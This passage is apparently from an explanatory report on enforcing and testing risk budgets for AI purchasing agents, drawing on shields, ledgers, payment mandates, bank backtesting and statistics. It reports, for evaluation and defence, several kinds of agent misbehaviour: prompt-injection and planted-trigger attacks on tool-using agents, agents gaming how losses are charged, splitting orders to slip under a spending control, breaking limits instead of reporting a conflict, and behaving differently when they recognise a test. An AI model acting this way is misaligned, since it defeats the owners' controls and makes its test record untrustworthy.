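The shield tightens this limit further when conditions look dangerous, such as in heavy traffic. If the proposed action's cost would exceed the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer action. Across four simulated driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007 without retraining the policy. The guarantee holds if the cost of each action is known and a safe enough alternative is always available.

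Equal shares suit driving better than purchasing, because driving involves small risks at every moment. With €10,000 and twenty working days, the furniture maker's agent could risk only €500 on the first day. The shield would block an order that might lose €2,000, even though that loss is well within the firm's total budget. After nineteen days without losses, the agent could risk all €10,000 at once.

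Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, don't divide the budget into shares. Their software compares the worst plausible results of each action with everything that remains:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software samples 200 possible outputs for it.
2. Fixed rules and a language model give each output a cost in risk points.
3. The software averages the costliest 5%, giving the worst the most weight.
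4. If the average fits within what is left of a 20-point budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent has to propose something else. After three failed retries, the software gives a safe reply and ends the task.

The researchers tested the method mainly against attackers who try to make an agent misuse its tools. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four models.

| Where the attacker hides the instruction | No defence | Best competing defence | Pan and colleagues |
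|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 77% | 64% | 45% |
| In material the agent reads | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| In a trigger planted beforehand | 85% | 64% | 35% |

Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but the method used 2.3 times as much computation. Both the running total and the focus on bad cases seem to matter. For GPT-5.2, attacks in the user's request succeeded 48% of the time with the full method, 81% without the shared budget, and 78% with the plain average cost.

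The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 36.7% in one test, but this figure doesn't measure how often the software blocks harmless actions. For every method in that comparison, the reported rate equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, and it is 43.3% even with no defence.

The scoring is the weak point for a principal with a budget in euros. The rules give the most dangerous class of action 12 points, then multiply by 2.2 if it is irreversible and by 1.8 if it involves an outsider. An irreversible payment to a supplier therefore starts at about 48 points, more than the whole budget. The rules ignore the amount, so a €10 payment starts with the same score as one of €1 million. The language model is given the details and may adjust the score, but there is no way to convert points into euros. When the researchers made a random 10% of the scores wrong, attacks succeeded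 barely more often. Scores that are consistently too low, which broke Mohammadi's ledger, would be a harder test.

Some limits don't need a price. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against formal rules, such as a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. If a call would break a rule, the agent has to generate another. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Blocking a call and letting the agent try again can thus improve its work. For the furniture maker, "never pay a supplier whose bank details changed this week" would work better as a rule of this kind than as a charge in euros.

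### Passing a limit from one agent to another

Delegation creates a timing problem that a single agent doesn't have. Khan had three sub-agents draw on one budget at the same time. Each call used 23 units, but the software had estimated 31.

| Arrangement | Total budget | Calls allowed | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, each sub-agent checks the balance and pays later | 60 | 3 | 69 |
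| Shared budget, one reservation at a time | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Budget split into three | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split into three | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first row, all three sub-agents saw a balance of 60 before any of them had paid, so all three went ahead. All thirty trials went over budget this way. Making the sub-agents reserve from the budget one at a time solves the problem, as does giving each its own share. Khan's software uses features of the Rust programming language to reject code in which two agents could spend the same share, so a programmer can't make this mistake.

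Fixed shares can leave budget unused, though. If the furniture maker split €10,000 evenly among five agents, none of them could pay a €7,000 deposit, even if the other four had risked nothing. Mohammadi instead checks every action against three ledgers: the agent's, the job's and the owner's. The limits on individual jobs can then add up to more than the total, because the owner's ledger still enforces the total. In the simulation, when one job went out of control, another job got 89% of its work done if jobs had their own ledgers, each limited to 60% of the total, compared with 48% if they did not.

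A ledger shows how much an agent lost but not who is to blame when that agent was acting for another. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility by how much authority each agent passed on. If a purchasing agent hands 80% of the authority over a decision to a freight agent, which hands half of its share to a customs agent, the freight and customs agents each bear 40% of the responsibility and the purchasing agent bears 20%. The framework has no experimental results yet. It also would not prevent losses, and the shares of blame add up to 100% regardless of the size of the loss.

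### Payment mandates and trading rules

Payment companies are well placed to enforce a limit because the money can't move without them. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present signs for a specific basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy later, such as when tickets go on sale, signs in advance for a price limit, a time and other conditions. The seller and the payment company can then check the purchase against the mandate.

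A mandate limits spending rather than loss. A purchasing agent allowed to spend €40,000 on timber can still buy the wrong grade. Like the $50,000 caps in Mohammadi's simulation, several valid mandates can also add up to more than the user can afford unless someone keeps a total.

Financial regulators already require something close to a reservation. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule has required brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. European Union rules on algorithmic trading require firms to check the price, value and volume of each order before sending it. Staff can override a block only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, and with approval from risk managers. These overrides resemble the separate exceptions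 in Mohammadi's ledger.

A limit can fail if no automatic control enforces it, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The regulator found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved but hadn't linked it to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades and relied on staff to notice problems. The regulator's rules don't cover a furniture maker's purchases, so a furniture maker would have to build or buy automatic controls itself.

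### Is training still worth the trouble?

There is a strong case that a good ledger makes training unnecessary. It works the same way whether the agent is careful or reckless, and it keeps working after an update or a change in conditions. The owner can lower the limit overnight without retraining anything. The ledger can also stop people who aren't using the agent. Training could not have prevented a second case that InfoQ describes, in which attackers stole a three-person agency's AWS keys and ran up $14,000 in a day, against a normal bill of $10 to $15 a month.

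However, a ledger protects the firm only from losses that someone has priced. It would miss the small workshop's loss or a leaked address if neither were on the price list. Even careful pricing leaves some risk, because the software can make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly approves one dangerous order in a hundred. The chance that at least one gets through in a month is 39% if a reckless agent proposes fifty dangerous orders, but 1% if a trained agent proposes one. As Tomashevskiy puts it, training can reduce how often an agent proposes something unsafe, and a shield can stop the proposals that remain.

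Refusing an action can also cause a loss. Suppose an agent with €5,000 left in its budget is buying materials for a batch of chairs, and the timber and the fabric would each use €3,000. The ledger approves the timber and then refuses the fabric, so the firm has chair frames it can't sell. The firm could avoid this by reserving the whole €6,000 at the start, because the ledger would then refuse the job before the firm had spent anything. But then the agent has to know in advance everything the job will need, and language-model agents tend to underestimate that.

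An agent also doesn't learn to plan from a ledger. Suppose it has a risk budget of €10,000 and receives four offers in one month, each of which could lose €5,000. In order of arrival, they would save the firm €500, €600, €4,000 and €5,000. An agent that accepts whatever the ledger allows takes the first two and saves €1,100. An agent that has learned what offers usually come later waits for the last two and saves €9,000. The ledger shows the same €10,000 used in both cases.

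Experiments support this. The glucose shield could do little for a badly trained policy. Lamb and colleagues trained language-model agents on budgets, and these agents finished more work within budget than untrained agents did. Stopping every run at the limit weakened that training, so a developer can train the agent in simulation without the cut-off and switch it on before the agent handles the firm's money.

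## What test would show that an agent keeps to its budget?

To find out what training achieved, a researcher has to switch the ledger off and run the agent in a simulated firm with simulated suppliers and a simulated bank account. Running the same months again with the ledger on shows how much protection it adds. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends testing safety controls this way, with everything else kept identical.

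### What to measure

On natural compliance, here the share of simulated months that end within budget, an agent that buys nothing scores 100%. The researcher therefore also has to record how much work the agent finishes within budget, and how large its overruns are. Three hypothetical agents show why:

| Agent | Natural compliance | Work finished within budget | Average overrun, when there is one |
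|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 100% | 0% | – |
| Sometimes slightly over | 98% | 80% | €500 |
| Rarely but hugely over | 99% | 80% | €90,000 |

The third agent complies more often than the second and does as much work, but it exceeds the limit by an average of €900 a month, compared with €10 for the second.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* reports all three measures. Overruns were fairly small under Gate and Gate-Neg, although neither reward penalises a large overrun more than a small one. The same may not be true of losses, because a single order can exceed a budget in euros by any amount.

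The researcher should also vary the limit. An agent that never risks more than €2,000 would stay within limits of €3,000 and €10,000 even if it ignored them. Running the same month under several limits, with the same offers and accidents, shows whether the agent takes more risk when the limit is higher.

The last measure is whether the agent reports trouble before it makes the commitment that would break the limit. To check whether a warning was justified, the researcher can save the simulation at that point and let a copy continue as if the agent had said nothing. Both missed breaches and false alarms matter. When Lin and colleagues asked models at each turn whether they could still finish within budget, GPT-5.2 Instant recognised 124 of 215 failing runs before they ended, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 62 of 169. But GPT-5.2 Instant also wrongly gave up at 6.6% of the checkpoints in successful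 runs, compared with 2.2% for Opus. Even at the 2.2% rate, an agent making fifty independent checks a month would raise at least one false alarm in about two-thirds of months.

### Which conditions to vary

The test should include at least these changes from the training conditions:

| Condition | Example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | €500 or €40,000, after training on €5,000 to €20,000 | Losses stay the same whatever the limit |
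| Unit and wording | Pounds, a share of turnover, or a limit stated in a finance manual | Compliance depends on the phrasing |
| Prices | The return fee rises from 5% to 30% | The agent keeps ordering as if returns were cheap |
| Length | A year of purchases instead of a month | Overruns become more common later in the job |
| Hidden or delayed costs | A penalty invoice arrives after 60 days | The agent treats unbilled losses as zero |
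| Chances to split or postpone | Orders under €500 escape the ledger, or storage delays a loss | Small orders or stored stock increase |
| Pressure to finish | No permitted order can meet the savings target | The agent breaks the limit instead of reporting the conflict |

Some failures may appear only when conditions coincide, such as a tight limit and an unreachable target. If each of the seven conditions is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, and testing each one 24 times takes 3,072 runs. If no run breaches the budget, that is strong evidence that the average breach rate is low, but 24 clean runs of any one combination can't rule out a breach rate of nearly 12% for that combination.

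The researcher needs two samples. One should contain the kinds of months the firm expects, in realistic proportions, so the researcher can estimate how often the agent will break its limit. The other should concentrate on difficult conditions to reveal the agent's weaknesses.

### A measure of loss that the agent has never trained on

If the test uses the same cost signal as training, it will miss the losses that the signal misses. The simulator should instead keep its own record of every loss the agent's actions cause, including losses that appear after the month ends, losses that fall on another agent's budget, and the small workshop's wasted materials. The test should also report the gap between this true loss and the amount charged to the budget. If the charged amount stays within budget while the gap widens, the agent has probably learned to exploit the way losses are charged.

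The developer must not train on the true loss or use it to choose between versions of the agent. Picking the best of twenty versions by their scores is a mild form of training, and the winner's score will overstate how well it keeps to its budget. The developer can fix this by testing the winner on a fresh set of simulated months, provided that set is used only once.

The test also has to be able to catch a bad agent, so the researcher should deliberately build one, for example by training it to split orders. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much passing a test lowers the odds that an agent is bad. Suppose a skilled tester can make a bad agent break its limit in 90% of attempts, but an acceptable agent in only 10%. A hundred tricks that each build on the last count as one attempt. If a new agent keeps to its limit through one attempt, the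 odds that it is bad fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts that catches bad agents once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But if the tester also makes acceptable agents break their limit in 85% of attempts, passing one attempt lowers the odds by only a third.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent breaks its limit with probability *p* in each run, its chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

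(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication. The table gives exact figures for an agent with no breaches and for an agent with one.

| To show a rate below | Runs needed with no breach | Runs needed with one breach |
|---|---|---|
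| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

To pass, an agent must be much safer than the target suggests. An agent that breaks its limit on average once in 3,000 months has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a breach. Even agents that meet the target may pose a substantial risk when many are deployed. If fifty agents each break their limits on average once in 1,000 months, there is a 45% chance of at least one breach in a year.

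Comparing two agents can take as many runs as certifying one. Kaur calculates that a researcher needs about 3,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that training halved the breach rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The researcher has to decide in advance when to stop. Someone who plans 3,000 runs but would extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one breach has a 7.6% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is 1 in 1,000, rather than the intended 5%. Some statistical bounds, however, stay valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run will fail in a way testing hasn't yet revealed, and tries it on samples of 3,000 coding sessions. A classic rough estimate of that chance is the number of failure types seen exactly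 once, divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of overrun each appeared once in 3,000 months, the chance of a new kind next month would be about 0.2%.

All of this arithmetic assumes independent runs. If the 3,000 runs consist of 120 scenarios repeated 25 times each, runs of the same scenario will tend to turn out alike. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

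Here *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 880 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Running new scenarios is therefore more informative than repeating old ones.

Clean results on short tasks are also weaker evidence about long ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must pass several milestones to do something dangerous. A purchasing agent might similarly have to get past four obstacles to avoid a spending control. Suppose testers start it ten times at each obstacle and it always fails. They can then be 97.5% confident that its chance of getting past all four in real use is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but over only ten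 attempts if it keeps its progress. An agent that takes notes on what failed is closer to the second case.

### Losses too rare to appear in the test

To test how an agent handles an event that happens once in 100,000 months, a researcher can create the event in simulation, because no feasible number of ordinary runs will show it. Suppose a major supplier collapses in 300 simulated months and the agent stays within its limit in all of them. The chance of a breach after a collapse is then at most about 1%. If a collapse happens once in 500 months, collapses cause a breach at most once in 50,000 months. Showing this with ordinary runs would take 150,000 of them without a breach.

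The saving comes from also assuming that the firm knows how often suppliers collapse and that the simulated collapse resembles a real one. If collapses happen once in 50 months, the bound is only 1 in 5,000. Stress cases also cover only the disasters that someone has thought of. The Basel Committee (2020), an international body of bank supervisors, prescribes some cases, which leaves less room for convenient choices. One case assumes that the three companies whose defaults would cost a portfolio the most have all defaulted, and that the bank recovers nothing. The furniture maker could test what happens if the three suppliers holding its largest deposits fail together.

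The alternative is to extrapolate from moderate losses to large ones. Extreme value theory suggests that, above a high enough threshold *u*, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is often close to

P(*L* > *u*) × (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *β* sets the typical size of the excess and *ξ* sets how slowly the chance of larger losses falls. When *ξ* is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(*x* − *u*)/*β*).

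Suppose the agent loses more than €2,000 in 50 of 1,000 simulated months, never loses more than €10,000, and *β* is €1,500. The estimated chance of losing more than €10,000 in a month is about 1 in 4,100 if *ξ* is 0 and 1 in 750 if *ξ* is 0.2. For a loss above €20,000, the estimates are about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 9,000. Fifty losses are too few to tell which value of *ξ* is right.

Extrapolation also assumes that large losses have the same causes as moderate ones. This is doubtful for an agent trained to respect a limit, because its losses may cluster just below the limit. It is false for an agent that guarantees other firms' debts, because that agent might have no losses until one ruins its own firm.

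### How banks check their loss estimates

*Backtesting* compares predicted losses with real ones. One form counts the days each year on which a bank's loss exceeds its 99% VaR. Each such day is called an *exception*, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of whether the number of exceptions fits the promised rate. For *x* exceptions in *T* days and a promised rate *p*, the test calculates

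LR = −2 ln [ (1 − *p*)^(*T*−*x*) *p*^*x* / ((1 − *x*/*T*)^(*T*−*x*) (*x*/*T*)^*x*) ]

The numerator is the probability of the observed record at the promised rate, and the denominator is its probability at the rate the bank actually experienced. MathWorks software, for example, compares LR with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects the model at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. For 250 days at 99%, the test accepts a model with one to six exceptions. It rejects a model with seven or more, and also one with no exceptions, because that model may be overstating risk. The 5% level is only approximate in a sample this small, since an accurate model has no exceptions 8.1% of the time.

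Supervisors use a simpler rule. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions over 250 days. The probabilities below follow from its figures.

| True chance of an exception each day | Green: 0–4 | Yellow: 5–9 | Red: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
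| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the stated rate has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. No single cut-off would catch most bad models without rejecting many good ones, so the committee added the yellow zone, where the bank has to show its model is sound. In the red zone, supervisors presume the model is unsound.

Much of this would work for the purchasing agent. Before each order, the ledger or the agent can record a loss estimate that the actual loss should exceed only 1% of the time, and the firm can later count how often it did. Kupiec's two-sided test suits these estimates, because ones that are never exceeded are probably blocking good purchases. For the €10,000 limit itself, a one-sided test is better, since an agent shouldn't fail for never breaking it.

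Two current rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* would also help. A day with a missing figure counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing records. Banks also count exceptions twice, once using their actual losses and once using the losses they would have had if they had kept the previous day's positions, and then use the higher count. The furniture maker could likewise record the agent's commitments each evening and track what those same commitments eventually cost, so that later savings can't hide a bad estimate.

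The main difference is that an agent's budget produces less data. A bank learns its trading loss the next day and gets 250 results a year. A monthly budget gives twelve, and the hinge deposit may take longer than a month to settle. Retraining the agent also makes its old record less relevant. Backtesting real purchases can expose a bad agent within a year or so, but it can't establish that breaches are rare. Counting breaches also ignores the size of each loss, which is why the 1996 framework has supervisors worry more about exceptions far above the estimate.

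### Guarantees from sampled scenarios

Some researchers go beyond counting failures and try to identify the situations in which an agent is safe. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do this for two simulated control tasks, a four-legged walker called Ant and a pole that the agent must balance on a cart:

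1. They record 1,000 runs of a trained agent and mark each as safe or unsafe.
2. A neural network compresses the situations in those runs into a few numbers.
3. In that compressed space, they draw a strict boundary around situations that look safe and a looser one around situations that might be.
4. They train the agent further from starting points that lead into the gap between the boundaries, then recalculate the bounds.

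The lower and upper bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour fell from 11% and 41% to 9% and 18% for Ant, and from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15% for the pole. Ordinary further training left the upper bounds above 40%. The method is useful for finding where an agent needs more practice, but an upper bound of 15% is still far above 1 in 1,000.

The underlying theorem also puts a price on tuning. If the developer adjusts *d* settings until all *N* sampled scenarios are free of violations, then for suitable (convex) problems the chance that the true violation rate exceeds *ε* is at most

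sum over *i* from 0 to *d* − 1 of C(*N*, *i*) × *ε*ⁱ × (1 − *ε*)^(*N*−*i*)

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenarios from *N*. With one setting, this is (1 − *ε*)^*N*, the formula behind the 3/*n* rule. With ten settings, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 15,700 clean scenarios instead of 3,000. A neural network has millions of settings or more, so it is far cheaper to test the finished agent on scenarios that played no part in its training.

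Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled runs represent real use. Every bound on future breaches in this section depends on some version of that assumption. An agent that never encounters a fraudulent supplier in testing could have a perfect test record and still pay every fraudulent supplier it encounters in real use.

### When the agent recognises the test

The assumption also fails if the agent behaves differently because it knows it is in a test, and current models can often tell. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and newer models did better than older ones within each of the three commercial model families. The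 researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether a model would think about it unprompted.

The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects behaviour is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, and another study in which the effects varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning the test had little effect on behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

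A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that suspect a test of ability from those that suspect a test of safety, and warns against pooling them. A purchasing agent might push harder to finish the job if it suspects a test of ability, but hold back if it suspects a test of safety. None of these studies measured compliance with a budget.

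If an agent complies only because it has recognised the test, 3,000 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one, since they all have the same cause. The researcher can check for this by running the same months in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from the firm's real catalogues, emails and order history. If the agent complies more often in the artificial version, its score there is too high. Equal compliance is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

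The firm can also check the agent in real use by comparing how often the ledger refuses its orders for lack of budget with how often the agent attempted breaches in the simulation. Each refused order is one that the agent would otherwise have placed. An agent that knows about the ledger may leave the checking to it and propose more than it otherwise would, so the researcher should also tell the agent about the ledger in some of the simulated months.
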